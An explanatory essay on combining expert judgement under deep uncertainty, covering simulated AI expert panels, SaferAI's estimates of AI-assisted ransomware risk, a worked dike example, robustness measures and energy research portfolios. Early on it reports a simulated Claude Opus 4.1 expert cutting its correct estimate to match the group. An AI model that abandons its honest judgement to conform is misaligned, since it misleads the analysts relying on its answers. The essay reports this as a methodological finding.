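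The reasons were more helpful for ransom payments. The experts' worksheet gave both the $550,000 that paying victims pay and the 30% of victims who pay. The human experts estimated the payment when a victim does pay. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims. The payment rate was a separate factor, so using this average would have counted refusals twice. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all the simulated experts started from about $550,000.

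Before the rewording, only one simulated expert on the Claude Opus 4.1 panel read the question as intended. It first estimated $575,000, then cut this to $275,000 after receiving the mediator's summary, reasoning that it was an outlier. The expert on the GPT-5.1 panel with the intended reading kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had read the question differently. Conformity can evidently spoil a simulated discussion as well as a human one, which is a good reason to keep the first-round answers.

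Rerunning the ransomware study cost about $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1, so an analyst can afford to try several wordings. Simulated panels are therefore useful for finding ambiguous questions before human experts see them.

Simulated panels are a weaker substitute for human experts on sea level. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a well-known elicitation on ice sheets and found that for 2050, under high warming, both AI models' medians were about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts. When they added a few years of newer observations, which were close to the earlier trend, GPT-5.1's median for 2300 fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. A few uneventful years are little evidence about whether an ice sheet will collapse over three centuries, so a town planning a dike should not lower its upper bound because of this result.

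### Which estimates apply to newer AI

The SaferAI researchers gave separate results for the "state of the art" in October 2025 and for an AI system that could solve even the hardest tasks they had chosen. AI systems have since become much better at hacking, so the "state of the art" estimates now describe older systems. The study is still usable because each estimate assumes a stated level of capability. An analyst can find the hardest task that a newer system reliably solves and use the estimates for that level.

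The researchers matched systems to levels only roughly. The best BountyBench result they used came from an OpenAI system that had found five flaws, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest out of 47. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, although it had found only two of them.

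The estimates for the hardest tasks probably fit today's leading systems best, but an analyst should confirm this with results for individual tasks. The human experts' disagreement about quantities was also greatest for these tasks. The study has no estimates for harder tasks, so it can't be used to distinguish a system that barely solves every task from one that solves them all easily. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

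### Many small estimates or one large one

Critics doubt that multiplying many small estimates improves on asking experts how much total damage they expect. If attacks became more profitable, more criminals would attempt them, and companies that lost more money would spend more on defence. An expert can allow for both effects when judging the total, but the SaferAI model does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, and it leaves out new defences. Critics also argue that if experts agree on every small estimate but disagree on the total, they must disagree about the model, and the analyst's choice of model then hides that disagreement.

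In the companion paper, Murray and colleagues accept part of this. Analysts who divide a risk into steps must specify particular routes to harm, and will miss some that an expert's overall judgement might have covered. Experts may also picture different methods for the same step, so the combined estimate may not correspond to any coherent attack.

They still prefer smaller questions, because each one is easier to answer and the results show which step contributes most to the risk. Narrow questions also make it more likely that everyone has the same scenario in mind, so that any remaining disagreement is about the number. The ransom question was narrow and could still be read in two ways, but researchers can find and fix such a problem, which would have been much harder to spot in a single estimate of total damage.

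In a Delphi study from June 2026, 272 experts rated AI risks directly. Direct ratings avoid the errors that build up when estimates are multiplied, and they demand less of each expert, which makes a large panel easier to run. But if two experts rate a risk differently, readers cannot tell from the ratings alone whether they disagree about the number of attackers, their chance of success or the damage.

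Neither approach has a record of correct predictions about AI-assisted attacks, so it would make sense to use both with the same experts. If their direct estimates of yearly damage differed greatly from the totals the model calculates from their answers to smaller questions, the analyst could ask them what the model had left out.

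## How the chosen bounds change which decisions look acceptable

The SaferAI researchers turned experts' ranges into a range of yearly losses by drawing random values. An analyst who has only bounds for a parameter can still calculate a range of outcomes, but that range is harder to interpret. The council must then decide which outcomes are good enough, and the same dike can pass or fail depending on how the analyst combined the experts' ranges.

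The calculations below use costs that are also invented. The dike that protects against a rise of 1.2 metres costs £30 million, and every metre of rise beyond that causes £100 million of flood damage. A larger dike costs £60 million and protects against a rise of 2.2 metres.

### From a range of inputs to a range of outcomes

Interval calculation uses only the bounds. The analyst finds the lowest and highest outcomes that any value in the range can produce. The smaller dike's total loss never falls as the sea rises, so the analyst only needs to check the two ends. The loss runs from £30 million to £130 million over the experts' envelope of 0.3 to 2.2 metres, and from £30 million to £60 million over the mean range of 0.4 to 1.5 metres.

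Checking only the ends of a parameter's range is not always enough to find a decision's best and worst results. A reservoir can fail from too little rain or too much, so it may perform best in the middle of the range. With several parameters, the analyst also has to search combinations of values, and ten parameters have 1,024 combinations of endpoints alone. This search gives the best and worst possible results, but not how likely they are.

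Sampling gives more detail, because the analyst can count how often the result is acceptable. Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022), in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, used sampling to run a model of floods on Italy's Po River 4,500 times. Analysts usually spread the sampled values evenly and draw each parameter independently. An even spread is itself a probability distribution, although analysts call this approach "scenario neutral" because it seems to favour no particular future. None of the dike experts endorsed an even spread.

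A probability box, or p-box, sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the parameter is at or below each value. It includes every distribution that stays between these limits, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one. *Probability Bound Analysis* (Iskandar, 2021) gives formulas for building a p-box from the few facts that health economists often have. The table applies a p-box to the probability that the sea stays within the smaller dike's limit of 1.2 metres.

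| What the analyst assumes | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds of 0.3 and 2.2 m only | 0% | 100% |
| The same bounds and a mean of 0.95 m | 28% | 100% |
| The same bounds and a median of 0.9 m | 50% | 100% |
| One of the three experts' bell-shaped beliefs is right | 43% | Almost 100% |

The 28% comes from the formula

(*x* − *μ*)/(*x* − *a*)

where *x* is 1.2 metres, *μ* is the mean and *a* is the lower bound. The least favourable distribution puts as much probability as it can just above 1.2 metres. To keep the mean at 0.95, it must balance this with some probability at 0.3 metres, and 28% is just enough. In the last row, the low figure is C's and the high one is A's.

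To pass a p-box through a model, Iskandar divides the probability scale into slices and reads an interval of parameter values from each. With a median of 0.9 metres, for example, half of the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.9 metres and the other half between 0.9 and 2.2. The smaller dike's loss is £30 million throughout the lower interval and anywhere from £30 million to £130 million in the upper one, so its expected loss is between £30 million and £80 million. The larger dike costs £60 million whatever happens, so the known facts are not enough to tell which dike is cheaper on average. An analyst who had sampled evenly would have obtained one figure for each dike and might not have noticed that the comparison was unresolved.

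With several parameters, the analyst takes every combination of slices, finds the lowest and highest outcomes within each, and adds up the probabilities. Three parameters with ten slices each give 1,000 combinations, and ten parameters give ten billion, so models with many parameters need coarser slices or shortcuts.

### When parameters depend on each other

Each of these methods can go wrong if the analyst treats related quantities as unrelated, for example by allowing impossible combinations. Suppose the town's existing sea wall copes with a rise of 0.5 metres, and each metre beyond that would also cause £100 million of damage. Over the envelope, the loss is £0 to £170 million if the town keeps the wall and £30 million to £130 million if it builds the smaller dike. Subtracting one range from the other suggests the dike could save up to £140 million or cost up to £130 million extra.

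Neither is possible, because both figures assume a rise of 0.3 metres for one structure and 2.2 metres for the other, when the sea level would be the same whichever one the town had. At any given sea level, the dike saves at most £40 million and costs at most £30 million more than keeping the wall. The model therefore has to compare the two structures at each sea level before the analyst takes the lowest and highest results.

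The opposite mistake is to miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the town floods only if the sea rises a lot and storms also become much stronger, and each has a probability of 5%. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.25%. If they always occur together, it is 5%, or 20 times as high. In general, for two events with probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability that both happen lies between

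max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and min(*p*, *q*)

These limits, called Fréchet bounds, allow for every possible form of dependence (*Probability boxes on totally preordered spaces for multivariate modelling*, 2011), so they are safe but often wide. Here they are 0% and 5%.

An analyst who knows something about how the parameters are related can narrow the result with a copula, a function that describes how quantities vary together, separately from how each varies alone. Ciullo and colleagues used one to link floods on the Po with floods on two of its tributaries, based on 29 years of simulated river flows. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) adds copulas and Fréchet-style bounds to p-box calculations, where analysts have often assumed independence. Iskandar's method, for instance, multiplies the probabilities of the slices, which is correct only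 if the parameters are independent.

Experts rarely give enough information to choose a copula. But an analyst can at least run the model once with the parameters independent and once with their harmful values occurring together, to see whether the decision changes.

### The dike's satisficing score

The simplest measure of robustness is the satisficing score:

satisficing score = number of tested cases in which the option meets the threshold ÷ number of tested cases

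*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to Herbert Simon, who pointed out that decision makers often look for an option that meets their requirements rather than the best one. The smaller dike meets the council's threshold for any rise up to 1.2 metres. If the analyst tests values spread evenly from *L* to *U*, the dike's score is (1.2 − *L*)/(*U* − *L*), or 100% if *U* is below 1.2. Suppose the council requires a score of at least 75%.

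| Rule for combining the experts' ranges | Combined range (m) | Satisficing score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 0.5 to 0.9 | 100% | Accept |
| Median of endpoints | 0.4 to 1.4 | 80% | Accept |
| Mean of endpoints | 0.4 to 1.5 | 73% | Reject |
| Envelope | 0.3 to 2.2 | 47% | Reject |

The experts, the dike and the council's standard are the same in every row. The upper bounds from the median and mean rules differ by only 10 cm, but that is enough to reverse the verdict. An analyst who chose the rule after seeing this table could give the council whichever answer it wanted, so the council should agree on the rule before seeing the results.

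The calculation behind these scores gives every centimetre of the range equal weight and ignores everything outside it, so the scores are not probabilities. If the experts have bell-shaped beliefs, the probability of a rise of no more than 1.2 metres is almost 100% for A, 82% for B and 43% for C. The equal-weight pool gives 75%, whichever of the four ranges the analyst tests. A council that wants a 75% chance of staying within the limit should ask for that probability directly.

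The score can also rise just because the analyst has added easy cases to the test. If the lower end of the mean range moves from 0.4 to 0.3 metres, the score rises from 73% to 75% and the dike passes, although it is no better at withstanding a rise of 1.5 metres than before.

### Regret

A different measure, regret, compares an option with the best one available in the same circumstances. For a dike of height *h* and a sea-level rise *s*,

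regret(*h*, *s*) = *L*(*h*, *s*) − lowest loss that any available dike would give at *s*

where *L*(*h*, *s*) is the total loss, including the cost of building. The analyst finds each dike's largest regret over the range and recommends the dike for which this is smallest, a rule called minimax regret.

Suppose the council has decided to replace the old wall and is choosing between the two dikes. If the sea rises by less than 1.2 metres, the larger dike costs £30 million more than necessary, so its largest regret is £30 million. If the sea rises by 2.2 metres, the smaller dike leads to a loss of £130 million when the larger one would have cost £60 million, so its regret is £70 million. Under the envelope, the council should therefore build the larger dike. Under the other three rules, the smaller dike has no regret, because it never costs more in total than the larger one for rises up to 1.5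 metres.

The disputed choice between averaging experts' quantiles and averaging their probabilities also affects which dike looks better. Averaging the dike experts' quantiles gives an upper bound of 1.5 metres, which favours the smaller dike. Averaging their probabilities, as the linear pool does, gives a 90% range that ends at 1.87 metres. At 1.87 metres the smaller dike's regret is £37 million, so this method favours the larger dike.

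Adding easy cases does not improve a decision's maximum regret, but that measure can depend entirely on the most extreme case in the range, so one expert's upper bound can determine which decision looks acceptable. McPhail and colleagues describe using the 90th percentile of regret instead, which is less sensitive to extremes but again depends on how the analyst spreads the cases across the range. They suggest satisficing measures for firm requirements, such as a city's need for enough water, and regret where people also worry about paying for more than they need. The town has both concerns, so reporting both measures would make sense.

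### Three studies of reservoirs, rivers and lakes

Reis and Shortridge (2020) found similar effects in a much larger model, of a planned reservoir system in Ethiopia. They tested four sets of assumptions about the future climate and two economic parameters: uniform distributions, normal distributions, and extended versions of each that covered a wider range. They measured satisficing and regret for the share of farmers' water demand the system met and for its net present value. The extended distributions gave lower robustness scores. The choice of distribution also affected which conditions the analysis identified as dangerous for the most robust design.

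Reis and Shortridge recommend sampling from extended, uniform distributions. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, because analysts can't find failures in conditions they don't test, but it is less helpful for deciding what is acceptable. If a council keeps its 75% requirement while the analyst widens the range towards harsher conditions, the standard becomes stricter without anyone deciding that it should.

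Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?*, examined drought in the Upper Colorado River Basin within the state of Colorado, where hundreds of users hold water rights. They built four sets of scenarios. One centred on the past century's conditions, one used climate projections, one used reconstructions of river flows from before modern records, and the last spanned all of these. The choice of set changed the parameter ranges, the factors that seemed most important and the ranking of users by robustness. According to a summary in Eos, the distribution of shortages among users could also differ starkly.

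A water agency that relied on one set of scenarios might monitor the wrong warning signs or protect the wrong users. Patrick Reed concludes in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020) that there is no strictly neutral way to explore such problems. His team advises planners to use several competing hypotheses about the future.

A third study, *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* by McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), seems more reassuring. It used the Lake Problem, a standard test case in which an imaginary town decides how much pollution to release into a lake over 100 years. Too much pushes the lake past a tipping point, but reducing pollution costs money. The researchers compared 4,611 pollution policies in 18,000 scenarios, grouped into 300 sets of 20 to 100 scenarios each. Some sets covered the parameter ranges evenly, some clustered around four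 distinct futures, and others ran from the best conditions to the worst.

A policy's robustness often differed by more than 10% depending on the type of scenario set. The number of scenarios usually mattered much less than where they lay. But the policies' ranking hardly changed on most of the 11 robustness measures. The main exceptions were measures based on the shape or lower half of the distribution of results. Rankings by best-case reliability were also unstable, because most policies tied at 100% and a tiny change in one policy's reliability could change its rank a lot.

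### Why rankings moved on the Colorado but not in the lake

These results do not conflict, because the researchers varied different things. Quinn and colleagues changed the ranges, whereas the lake study drew every set of scenarios from the same ranges for five parameters, such as 0.1 to 0.45 for the rate at which the lake naturally removes pollution. The policies' ranking depended little on how the scenarios were distributed within those ranges, but the study did not test whether different bounds would change it.

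McPhail and colleagues cite a study of airport planning in which the bounds did change which plan did better. A fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the researchers considered a narrow range of future demand, but worse when they considered a wide range.

The two studies also ranked different things, policies in the lake study and water users in the Colorado one. In the lake, less pollution improves water quality in almost any conditions, so the policies probably tend to keep their order. Colorado's water users differ in location, legal rights and needs, and Reed notes that even neighbouring farmers with similar rights can be vulnerable to different pressures. A drought that hurts one user may not hurt another, so changing the mix of droughts changes which users look most secure.

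The ranking of options can change even when the bounds stay fixed. In Ciullo and colleagues' study of the Po, the deeply uncertain parameter was the water level at which a levee would break. They first assumed an even spread of values from the top of the levee to 2 metres below it, and compared doing nothing, raising the levees and strengthening them. They then replaced the even spread with each of 15 bell-shaped distributions, centred between 0.6 and 1.3 metres below the top.

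In the area with the most damage, strengthening ranked first under every belief. In two other areas, raising the levees ranked first if they were weak, and doing nothing did if they were strong. Surprisingly, strengthening ranked first in a fourth area under the even spread but under none of the 15 beliefs. One of these beliefs had the same average as the even spread, so the difference seems to come from how much probability lay near the extremes.

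The larger dike scores 100% under all four rules for combining the ranges, so it never ranks below the smaller one. This stable ranking is not enough for a council with a fixed standard, because the smaller dike still changes from acceptable to unacceptable, and the council may have only enough money for that one. A change of 10% in robustness can change the verdict on an option that is close to the threshold.

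### Finding the flip point

Since the bounds are uncertain too, an analyst can move one bound until it changes whether the dike passes, and report the value at which this happens, called the flip point. The table shows flip points for the upper bound, with the lower bound at 0.4 metres.

| Test for the smaller dike | Upper bound above which it fails (m) |
|---|---|
| Meets the threshold in every tested case | 1.20 |
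| Satisficing score of at least 75% | 1.47 |
| Largest regret no higher than the larger dike's | 1.80 |
| Satisficing score of at least 50% | 2.00 |

For the 75% test, the flip point comes from setting (1.2 − 0.4)/(*U* − 0.4) equal to 0.75 and solving for *U*. The median rule's upper bound of 1.4 metres is only 7 cm below the flip point and the mean rule's 1.5 metres is 3 cm above it, so a small change in either bound could reverse its verdict. The experts would not need to settle whether the range should end at 1.9 or 2.2 metres, because the smaller dike fails all but the last test either way.

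The analyst should also move bounds together, because a table of the values at which each bound alone changes the decision would not show their combined effect. Starting from the median range of 0.4 to 1.4 metres, the dike scores 76% if only the upper bound is raised to 1.45 and 78% if only the lower bound is raised to 0.5. If both are raised, the score falls to 74% and the dike is no longer acceptable.

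Info-gap decision theory similarly measures how far conditions can move from a best estimate before an option stops being acceptable. If the best estimate is 0.95 metres, the average of the experts' midpoints, the smaller dike has a margin of 0.25 metres. McPhail and colleagues object that this measures robustness only around the best estimate, which is what people dispute when uncertainty is deep. With several parameters, the method also assumes that uncertainty grows at the same rate for all of them. Flip points for separate bounds do not need a best estimate, but they still depend on the values the analyst gives to everything else.

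Ciullo and colleagues offer a cheap way to find the belief that changes a verdict. The analyst runs the model once on evenly spread values and then gives each run a weight:

weight = probability density under the new belief ÷ probability density under the even spread

The weighted share of acceptable runs estimates the score under the new belief. If the runs are spread evenly over the envelope, a run at 0.6 metres gets a weight of about 4.2 under A's belief and 0.6 under C's. The analyst can try hundreds of beliefs this way without rerunning the model.

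Reweighting cannot show what happens under conditions that were never simulated, such as 2.5 metres when the runs stop at 2.2. The results also become unreliable when a belief is much narrower than the tested range, because a few runs then receive most of the weight. The analyst should therefore begin with many runs over a range wider than any expert's, which is the best argument for Reis and Shortridge's extended distributions.

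A published flip point is also useful after the town has built the dike, because the town can check whether new evidence, such as a revised projection, has crossed it and should reopen the decision. Shortridge (2016), in *Robust Water Resources Management Under Climatic and Environmental Uncertainty*, gives the example of Ho Chi Minh City, where engineers designed flood defences for the climate projections available in 1999. By 2013, researchers expected those defences to be inadequate for newer projections of rainfall and sea level.

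### Which bounds deserve more work

Experts' limited time should go to the bounds that could change the decision. Analysts often use sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input contributes to the variation in a model's results, to choose which parameters to study further. They may then fix each input that seems unimportant at a single value.

If an overconfident expert gives too narrow a range for an important parameter, the parameter can look minor, and the analyst may then fix it at a single value and never ask about it again. Suppose a result is the sum of two independent parameters, each spread evenly over a range of the same width. Each accounts for half of the result's variance. If the analyst doubles the width of one range, that parameter accounts for 80% of the variance and the other for only 20%, because variance grows with the square of the width.

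Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, applied seven sensitivity analysis methods to three environmental models, the largest with around 200 parameters. The methods generally agreed on which parameters mattered most. Choosing the parameter ranges was a bigger problem, and the researchers call it "an extremely crucial step". They had to go back and forth with specialists, checking whether the results made sense and then reconsidering the inputs. Analysts should probably spend less time choosing between methods and more time questioning the ranges.

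Babich Morrow (2025) argues in *From climate risk to action* that analysts usually study how uncertain inputs affect the estimated climate risk, but decision makers also need to know how those inputs affect the choice of action. One parameter can change the estimated damage by millions of pounds without changing which dike is best, while a small change in another can make a different dike the best choice.

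In the dike example, the experts' lower bounds run from 0.3 to 0.5 metres. Varying the lower bound across that range moves the flip point for the 75% test only between 1.43 and 1.50 metres and does not change the flip point for regret. Their upper bounds run from 0.9 to 2.2 metres, a range that includes every flip point in the table. If the town can have one more day with its experts, it should use that day to discuss how fast the Antarctic ice could retreat, because that is the main reason their upper bounds differ.

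## Agreeing on a decision without agreeing on the parameters

Another day of discussion may not settle how fast the Antarctic ice will retreat. Expert A may still expect a slow retreat and expert C a fast one, but the town still has to choose a dike. The council can ask whether the same dike is best under both experts' views, or at least whether one dike can be ruled out under both.

People usually agree on assumptions about the future first, then look for the best option under them. Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), in *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, point out that stakeholders often know which assumptions favour the option they want, and press for them. Their example is a $20 billion system to protect New Orleans from the strongest hurricanes. With a 7% discount rate, today's hurricane frequency and insurers' damage figures, the expected benefits are $1.3 billion. With a 3% rate,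 a fivefold rise in frequency over the century and damage three times as high, they are $46 billion. Both sets of assumptions are defensible, so an argument about the project can easily turn into an argument about the discount rate.

### Starting from the options

Kalra and colleagues recommend reversing the order, as in Robust Decision Making. Analysts and stakeholders first list their goals, their options and the uncertain factors. The analysts then use a computer model to test each option under hundreds or thousands of combinations of values for those factors. They look for the conditions in which an option fails, and people either improve the option and retest it or decide which remaining weaknesses they can accept.

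The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, used the method on its long-term plan. Climate models for the region disagreed on whether winters would become wetter or drier, and their projected changes in precipitation ranged from −19% to +8%. The analysts tested the plan in 200 futures and found unacceptably high costs in 120. The plan did badly when the climate was drier, when the agency could import less water and when less water soaked into the ground. The agency added more recycling and more storage of surplus water, which cut the number of high-cost futures to 25.

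Kalra and colleagues report that the analysis helped the agency win support even from customers who doubted climate change. This is plausible, because nobody had to accept a climate forecast to see under what conditions the plan would perform poorly. But Kalra and Lempert worked at RAND, where the method comes from, and they offer no comparison with an agency that planned in the usual way.

In a study of how to regulate the outflow from Lake Superior, boating, shipping, hydropower and environmental groups first said which lake levels they would find unacceptable. Analysts worked out which climates would produce those levels under each plan, without using climate projections, and only then estimated how plausible those climates were. They gave a range of probabilities from climate models, historical records and expert opinion, and members of the study board could rely on whichever sources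 they trusted. Two plans did best over a very wide range of climates but would still fail in some quite plausible ones, so the board also recommended a programme for adjusting the plan later.

This approach still needs several judgements about bounds, starting with which futures to test. Kalra and colleagues advise testing beyond the range of the climate models, because the models probably share some errors, but someone must choose how far beyond. The count of 120 failures in 200 futures, like a satisficing score, is not a probability, so people still have to judge whether the conditions that cause failure are likely enough to matter. The dike experts would disagree about this too, since A thinks a rise above 1.2 metres is almost impossible and C thinks it is more likely than not.

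The reversed order probably helps most when it leads people to a better option. The town could build the smaller dike on foundations wide enough to raise it later. A might consider the extra width a small waste and C might consider it essential, but both could accept it if it were cheap. Similarly, in 2008 Copenhagen's water managers designed drains for 70% more runoff than the city then had. They had not calculated the 70% precisely, but extra capacity is cheap to include in the design and very expensive to add later.

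### Dropping options that lose under every belief

If the experts supply whole distributions, an analyst can sometimes eliminate an option without deciding whose distribution is right. Let *V*(*x*, *f*) be the expected result of option *x* under belief *f*, where a higher number is better. Option *x* belief-dominates option *y* if

*V*(*x*, *f*) ≥ *V*(*y*, *f*) for every belief *f* in the set, with *V*(*x*, *f*) > *V*(*y*, *f*) for at least one

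In this invented example, two experts' beliefs give three options the following scores:

| Option | Expected score under belief 1 | Expected score under belief 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 4 |
| Q | 6 | 7 |
| R | 5 | 3 |

P and Q each outperform R under both beliefs, so the decision maker can drop R. Both P and Q remain, because each is better than the other under one belief. Averaging the beliefs would not make R the best option. If belief 1 has weight *w*, P's lead over R is 5*w* + (1 − *w*), which is positive for any weight from 0 to 1. The choice between P and Q depends on the weight, and P is better only if *w* is more than 3/7.

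The same test gives a clear result for the dikes. The table shows each dike's expected total loss, using the costs from the previous section and bell-shaped probability distributions for the beliefs.

| Expert | Smaller dike (£ million) | Larger dike (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 |
| B | 33 | 60 |
| C | 57 | 61 |

The smaller dike belief-dominates the larger one, so a council that cared only about expected loss could choose it without settling the argument about ice. Minimax regret over the experts' envelope favoured the larger dike because it was calculated at the worst sea level, without accounting for how unlikely that level was. The council may still prefer the larger dike, because its standard concerns how often the sea tops the dike. Adding a fourth expert could also overturn the result. If that expert were as uncertain as C but expected a rise of 1.5 metres, they would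 put the losses at about £70 million for the smaller dike and £63 million for the larger, and neither dike would then dominate.

Bounds on probabilities can be enough to rule options out, as Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021) show in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*. In 2012, people found marbled crayfish, an invasive species that clones itself, in a Swedish waterway. Managers had six options, from doing nothing to draining the water and poisoning whatever remained. Nobody knew whether any crayfish had survived the winter, so the researchers let the initial probability of survival range from 10% to 90%. They let the chance that trial fishing would detect survivors range from 10% to 50%. They also used ranges for the effectiveness of most of the methods and for the weights given to cost, feasibility and environmental harm.

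The researchers dropped an option if its best possible expected score was below another option's worst. This eliminated a treatment that raised the water's pH, and also poison, although the experts thought poison was certain to work. Repeating the test separately for each extreme combination of the survival and detection probabilities eliminated dredging too. The managers had chosen to do nothing, one of the three remaining options, but the researchers thought removing crayfish by fishing would have been better because it had the best worst case. One expert, who co-wrote the study, supplied the scores and weights, so the study is a better example of deciding with imprecise numbers than of reconciling people who disagree.

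### Core, borderline and exterior projects

Governments often choose a portfolio of projects, and several portfolios may remain after the dominance test. A project is in the core if every remaining portfolio includes it, in the exterior if none does, and borderline otherwise. Any portfolio that leaves out a core project or includes an exterior one is dominated by another portfolio.

Suppose that P consists of a pumping station and a sea wall, Q of a pumping station and a restored marsh, and R of a sea wall and a flood gate. P and Q survive, so the pumping station is in the core, the gate is in the exterior, and the wall and the marsh are borderline. If new evidence shows that belief 1 is right, only P is left. The pumping station stays in the core and the wall joins it, while the gate stays in the exterior and the marsh joins it. In general, narrowing the set of beliefs can remove portfolios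 but cannot bring back a dominated one (exact ties aside), so a project that was in every surviving portfolio remains in every surviving portfolio.

Adding a belief can undo this. If a new expert's belief gives R a score of 9 and P and Q only 5 each, R is no longer ruled out. R has no pumping station, so the pumping station becomes borderline, and so does the gate. A town can therefore start on a core project while its experts refine their existing views, but the project may stop being core if a new expert's belief is added.

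### Thirteen energy portfolios out of 243

Baker and colleagues applied this to public research spending on five technologies: solar power, nuclear power, carbon capture and storage, electricity from biomass, and liquid biofuels. Each could receive a low, medium or high budget, which makes 243 (3⁵) possible portfolios. The three sets of beliefs came from elicitation projects at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass), Harvard, and the Italian research institute FEEM.

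The researchers wanted the cheapest way to limit warming to about 2°C. They drew 1,000 combinations of future technology costs and efficiencies, and used a model of energy, the economy and the climate to calculate the cost of meeting the target with each. They then reweighted the 1,000 results to match each team's beliefs about what each portfolio would achieve. They added the research budget to the reweighted costs, after multiplying it by four because money spent on research has other valuable uses.

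Only 13 of the 243 portfolios remained. All 13 had a high budget for bioelectricity, which put that project in the core. All had a medium or high budget for nuclear power, so a low nuclear budget was in the exterior. Solar power, biofuels and carbon capture each appeared at all three budget levels. A government could therefore have chosen a high bioelectricity budget and ruled out a low nuclear one without deciding which team to believe.

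The count of 13 may be slightly too high. By the costs that Baker and colleagues list, three of the 13 are more expensive than another of the 13 under all three sets of beliefs, so the definition would exclude them. The conclusions about bioelectricity and nuclear power also hold for the remaining ten, but they depend on a single model and on each team's expert judgements having already been reduced to one distribution per technology and budget.

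### Rules that pick one option

The dominance test usually leaves more than one option, and decision theorists have proposed many rules for choosing among them. Averaging gives each belief a weight and picks the option with the best weighted average result. Maxmin picks the option that does best under the belief least favourable to it. Minimax regret works as it did for the dikes, but compares expected results under each belief instead of losses at each sea level.

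In the example with P, Q and R, maxmin picks Q because its worst score is 6, compared with 4 for P. The other two rules pick P, which has a higher average than Q (7 against 6.5) and a smaller maximum regret (3 against 4). None of the rules picks R.

The rules also lead to different energy research portfolios. The table shows each rule's portfolio and its expected total cost in trillions of dollars. All three portfolios include a high budget for bioelectricity and a medium budget for nuclear.

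| Rule | Solar | Biofuels | Carbon capture | Cost, Harvard | Cost, FEEM | Cost, UMass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | Low | Medium | Medium | 21.8 | 24.4 | 15.2 |
| Minimax regret | Medium | High | Medium | 21.5 | 24.2 | 16.2 |
| Maxmin | High | Low | High | 21.3 | 22.7 | 20.0 |

Maxmin focuses on FEEM's beliefs, under which most portfolios cost the most. Compared with the equal-weight choice, its portfolio saves $1.7 trillion if FEEM is right and costs $4.8 trillion more if UMass is right. A government might accept that trade-off as insurance, but it should do so knowingly. Baker and colleagues tried 5,150 ways of weighting the three teams, and the maxmin portfolio was among the worst three of the 13 portfolios in half of those weightings.

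Minimax regret has a different weakness. Adding an option nobody wants can change the choice. Suppose a new option scores 1 under belief 1 and 9 under belief 2. P's largest regret rises from 3 to 5, while Q's stays at 4, so the choice switches from P to Q. Averaging avoids this but requires weights on the beliefs, and people who could agree on those weights would have little need for the other rules.

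Baker and colleagues prove that, under each of the six rules they examined, at least one best option survives the dominance test. Maxmin and minimax regret can also tie a dominated option with a better one. For example, an option that scores 6 under both beliefs has the same worst case as Q, although Q is better under belief 2. Removing dominated options first therefore makes sense, whichever rule is used afterwards.

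Seven of the 13 surviving portfolios were not chosen by any rule the researchers tried. Some may still be good compromises for people who can't agree on a first choice. One, for example, never ranked first under any weighting but ranked in the top three almost as widely as the equal-weight choice did.

### When the models disagree too

In *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust when models and experts disagree*, Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff also accounted for disagreement about how much harm climate change will do. They combined the same three elicitation projects with three economic models of climate damage (DICE, FUND and PAGE) to make nine sets of beliefs. They assumed a carbon tax instead of a fixed temperature target, and added the cost of climate damage to the total.

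With a tax of $125 per ton of carbon dioxide, 16 of the 243 portfolios remained, all with high budgets for solar power and bioelectricity. The earlier finding about nuclear power no longer held, because some of the 16 gave it a low budget. Almost every weighting of the three teams favoured a high nuclear budget under DICE and a medium one under FUND and PAGE. The tax kept warming below 2.5°C, and at those temperatures DICE estimates the most damage. More research on nuclear costs would do little to settle the nuclear budget, since the disagreement is mainly about climate damage.

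Adding beliefs cannot by itself move a project into the core, so solar power must have entered it because the researchers also changed the policy and how they measured costs. Kanyako and colleagues found that 37 portfolios survived with a $50 tax and 56 with no climate policy. Weaker policies allow more warming, so the disagreement about damage matters more. Four portfolios survived under all three policies, and they would be a sensible place for negotiators to start.

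### Agreement for contradictory reasons

People can also agree on an option because their mistaken beliefs happen to favour it. Suppose two councillors are voting on a dike. One wants new housing behind it and is 90% sure that the dike will bring housing. The other wants a nature reserve there and is 90% sure that the dike will bring a reserve. Each counts the outcome they want as +10, the other outcome as −10, and the extra tax as −1. Both expect a gain of 7, so both vote for the dike.

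At least one of the two councillors is badly wrong. If the true probability of housing is *p*, the first councillor's expected gain is 20*p* − 11 and the second's is 9 − 20*p*. These add up to −2 for any *p*, so at least one councillor has an expected loss.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for agreement on a decision for different reasons. The Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Mongin argued that this follows only if people also share their reasons for the preference. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds voting rule because each camp believes it has more than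 two-thirds of the votes.

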